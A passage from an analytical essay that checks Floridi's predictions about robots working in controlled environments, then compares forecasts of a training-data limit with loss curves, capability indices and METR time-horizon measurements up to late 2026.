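A defender would reply that Waymo envelops its cars, because it maps an area in detail before offering rides there and keeps its cars within it. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars in more than 860 square kilometres in San Francisco, and 100 cars in 130 square kilometres in Dallas. Waymo can also shrink the envelope, as it did in 2026 when it stopped using freeways for over two months, then gradually returned to them from the end of July.

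Waymo's remote staff still help its driverless cars. In California, they assisted 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate per 1,000 miles was 4.9, the same as in the previous quarter.

This defence is partly right, because a service area closely matches the original meaning of a robot's envelope. But choosing a suitable place is different from changing one. If both count as enveloping, almost any machine that works in some places and not in others would confirm the forecast. A more useful test is how much effort each new area takes. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo added all that territory within a week. The week doesn't include earlier preparation, but the speed suggests that the boundary is becoming less of an obstacle.

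Floridi was right that driverless cars would succeed first under controlled conditions. They aren't yet a commodity, since most people live outside the service areas, and these services still don't cover his example of a village school bus. Waymo's expansion to Denver will test its cars in snowy winters.

### Football and table tennis

Floridi's safest prediction, that "a team of androids that wins the world cup is science fiction", still holds. RoboCup, an international robot competition, aims to have a robot team beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. When humanoids played three-a-side football in Beijing in June 2025, staff had to carry some fallen robots off on stretchers. Few people in 2019 would have disagreed with Floridi on this, so the prediction is little evidence that his theory is better than common sense.

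Table tennis is a better test, and Floridi himself mentioned it as less clear-cut. It takes a lot of physical skill, but the table, net and ball are standard and a player covers little ground. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won all its matches against beginners, 55% against intermediate players and none against advanced ones. It was an arm on rails rather than an android, and had trained largely in simulation, using recordings of human play. This fits Floridi's preference for specialised machines in controlled spaces, but it also shows that a machine can acquire considerable skill instead of avoiding the need for it.

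### Laundry and household robots

In 2012, a team in Madrid built TEO, a humanoid robot that later learned to iron shirts. One of its developers said that people would have such robots in their homes. Floridi strongly doubted it. He thought box-like machines were more likely, such as Effie, an ironing cabinet, and FoldiMate, a folding machine, though he warned that they might be expensive or unreliable. So far he has been wrong, since FoldiMate's maker closed in 2021 and neither machine has become an ordinary household appliance.

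Robots that handle loose clothes have advanced instead. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a two-armed robot on wheels that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes. Generalist AI trains its models to sort, button and hang clothes in a real workplace, and it has fitted a scaling law to the results:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the robot's next action, D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants. The formula implies that more recordings keep reducing the error. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, it sets no minimum error, so it probably can't hold forever, and a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that the robot will fold a shirt successfully. This approach is still the opposite of enveloping, because the robot learns to handle clothes as they are.

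Floridi's doubts about humanoids have held up better than his confidence in boxes. Neither of these laundry systems needs legs, and according to one conclusion from the discussion Huxiu reported, a wheeled base with a lift might be enough for over 95% of current tasks. The company 1X did begin taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, but it planned for remote operators to guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

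The same discussion also included a direct challenge to Floridi's forecast, on the grounds that earlier automation changed the environment to suit machines, but the new generation of robots has to adapt to human society. Businesses that use such robots still rely on people to take over when the robots get stuck. The panel therefore thought that how many robots one remote supervisor can look after is a key measure of whether the robots pay for themselves.

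## Forecasts of a data limit compared with what happened

Roboticists were short of data from the start. Developers of language models began with a huge stock of human text, and many people have tried to forecast what will happen when it runs out. They often speak of a "data wall", but the phrase covers three separate claims:

1. Exhaustion: developers will use all the suitable human text.
2. Shrinking gains: pretraining will then improve models less and less.
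3. Slowdown: AI as a whole will then improve more slowly.

A developer might use every good web page and still improve pretraining by repeating or rewriting those pages. If pretraining did stall, reinforcement learning might keep improving models. A forecast that data will run out therefore implies a slowdown only if the forecaster also argues that running out would stall pretraining and that this would slow AI progress.

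### What the forecasters predicted

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. Their later summary of that forecast gives 2024, presumably the central estimate. They also saw about a 20% chance that a lack of data would markedly slow the growth of models by 2040, so even then they thought data would probably not be a big obstacle.

Their 2024 update also forecast that text would run out, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The team wrote that progress beyond 2030 would need new techniques, such as generating data, learning from images and video, or learning more from each token. At the time, text written by AI (mostly hybrid data in Floridi's terms) had reliably helped only in narrow areas like mathematics and programming. The team still expected the new techniques to succeed, because companies would spend far more on the problem once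 text became scarce.

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that AI had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. He predicted that pretraining as we know it would end, which is a strong version of the claim about shrinking gains, but he gave no date or probability. He suggested that AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when models answer questions might take its place, and he didn't predict a slowdown.

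Others were drawing similar conclusions. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, pointed to a year in which the leading companies had released surprisingly strong small models but no dramatically better big ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

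Almost two years later, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert assessment every five years, gave a similar warning. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the AI100 panel concluded in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the best models cost too much. This warning was about inputs and again included no probability. The panel expected the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

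### Have developers used up the text?

The 2022 forecast was based on an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, so demand passed that figure when forecast. But the estimate was too low, and text didn't run out. In 2023, other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than curated collections, can be better training data. That finding raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and evidence that models can learn from the same text several times raised it by another factor of two to five.

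The 2024 forecast is untested, since its range of dates has only just begun and the leading companies keep their dataset sizes secret. One clue comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in December. According to the report, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

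At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 18 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3 used. At a hundred times that ratio, it would use about 180 trillion. If the largest datasets had kept growing at the rate Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated, they would have reached roughly 160 trillion tokens by December 2026. Anthropic has therefore probably not come close to using all the public text, unless it trains fairly small models on extreme amounts of it. It could still be short of good text on particular subjects, and other companies may use more.

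### Did pretraining stop improving?

For a while, the forecasts of a data limit seemed right. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing for its price. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training models, reports that the GPT-4.5 team saw learning more from limited new data as the key to further progress, which sounds a lot like Sutskever's worry.

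OpenAI and Anthropic have since published the loss of their pretrained models. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. The two companies' losses aren't on a common scale, so only the trends are worth comparing. 凤凰网 lists OpenAI's figures alongside scores on a capability index, Anthropic's internal version of the one that Epoch AI maintains:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
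|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5's pretraining worked. The model had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. But OpenAI had already released o1, which used reinforcement learning to gain more than 15 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly because a better way of improving models had just appeared.

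Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It had not changed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, although the capability index had risen from 130 to 140.5. Anthropic had probably kept the same pretrained model, or something close to it, and improved the training that followed. A flat stretch in one company's curve can therefore mean that the company didn't try to build a better base model, rather than that it tried and failed.

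The loss then fell again, to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The released models hardly show the sharp turn downwards that 凤凰网 describes in 2026. Their loss fell by about 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at a similar rate from 0.250 to 0.237 in 2026. Three unreleased models do show a faster fall, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. Still, even a steady rate counts against the claim about shrinking gains, because each further reduction gets harder as a model approaches the loss that no training can remove.

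The decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up much more. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed six and a half years to get from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

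A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to the comment, and then two years of research and a backlog of computing power took effect almost at once. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is right, the flat stretch before 2026 came from trouble at one company. A shortage of text would be a poor explanation, since the loss began to fall faster when less unused text remained.

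Some of the bend in the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts it himself. He also notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small, and that it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came too early to explain the fall in 2026. A bigger problem is that the sample consists of code. OpenAI may have trained its recent models on much more code, some of it written by earlier models, which would lower the loss on this sample without making them better at predicting ordinary prose.

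The evidence from both companies refutes the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains by the end of 2026. The more careful claim that gains will shrink once developers have used all the text remains untested, because they probably haven't used it all yet. The curves also don't show that human text alone was enough for these gains. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms with most of the growth in capability, and neither company has disclosed how much of its pretraining text is generated by models. If the share is large, Sutskever could fairly say that pretraining as he knew it did end.

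### Did AI progress slow?

AI progress sped up after the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

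Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were reasonably accurate. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%.

Forecasts that ran into 2026 did worse. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The scores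 don't show why people underestimated progress, or how many forecasters were counting on a shortage of data.

METR has also looked for obstacles from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A serious shortage of data would be such a bottleneck. But outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

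A lack of data did not slow AI by the end of 2026, and none of the forecasts described above predicted that it would. The closest was from Villalobos and colleagues, who gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would slow growth in the size of models by 2040.

### Why a limit on one input need not limit output

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. The Chinchilla formula shows how far computing power can substitute for text. Suppose a developer wants the same loss as Chinchilla but has less text, and reads each token once. With the original constants, the developer would need:

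| Text available | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| As much as Chinchilla | 70 billion | The same |
| Half as much | 5 times as many | 2.5 times as much |
| A quarter | About 2,200 times as many | About 550 times as much |
| An eighth | No number is enough | – |

If half the text were lost, a rich company could cover the cost of the extra compute within a year or so. Losing three quarters would be ruinously expensive. With only an eighth of the text, the data term alone is larger than Chinchilla's entire loss above the floor, so no amount of compute could make up for the missing text.

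Better algorithms can move these limits. If a new training method makes each token as useful as two were before, a developer can train an equally good model on half the text without adding parameters. Ensembles and rewriting have already produced gains of this kind in small experiments. A developer who keeps finding such methods may never reach the limit, although it still exists.

Reinforcement learning is a different kind of substitute because it can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. Ivanov estimated that open models improve at about half the usual pace when loss is held fixed, and the result hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which he isn't sure of, a complete halt in pretraining would roughly halve the speed of progress.

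Loss and capability are also only loosely connected in Anthropic's recent models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell more than five times as much, by 0.011, but the index rose by almost the same amount, 4.8 points.

Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. Much of the compute that used to go into a bigger training run can now go into getting more out of the available data.

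But inputs can also depend on each other. If OpenAI had skipped GPT-4o's pretraining, no amount of practice against a proof checker would have helped the model, because hardly any of its attempts would have earned a reward.

### Have developers only postponed the limit?

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the recent gains were a one-off. Suppose a company's computing budget triples every year, and within two years the company raises the share spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 450-fold, but the share can at most double again, so this compute will soon grow no faster than the budget. If gw is right about the backlog at OpenAI, the sudden fall in its pretraining loss was a one-off too. The limit on human text would then start to matter a few years later than people expected, after developers had used up the easy substitutes.

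This is a serious argument, and nothing that happened by December 2026 rules it out. It would gain support if several companies' loss curves flattened at about the same time while their budgets kept growing, and if growth in the capability index also slowed.

Developers could test it more directly by training a model on half the human text and measuring how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. The formula predicts about 2.5 times as much for a model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text. The multiple would be much higher for a model that already had too little text for its size, so an increase from one generation of models to the next would be an early sign that text was becoming the limit.

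Another possibility is that progress will continue mainly where computers can check the work. METR's November tests give this some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models could be improving at tasks that are hard to score even if they are still bad at some of them.

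The measures that show AI progress speeding up may also give too much weight to checkable work. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but one of the four was METR's time horizon and another combined several mathematics tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. The horizons are for 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. By Naam's figures, the observed horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

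The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. But Naam himself discusses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less of this data, may be far ahead. Everyday work also differs from a benchmark in ways that have little to do with training data, such as missing files and vague instructions.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply. This is harder to explain if AI improves only at work a computer can check, because people judge the index's freelance projects. Removing faults that a computer could detect probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

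If progress is confined to checkable work, the gap that Naam describes should keep widening, as he says it did between June and October 2026. Experts who rate legal advice or research proposals without knowing who wrote them should also see little improvement while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising. METR could repeat its test-design task with each new generation of models, since models have produced no useful designs so far.
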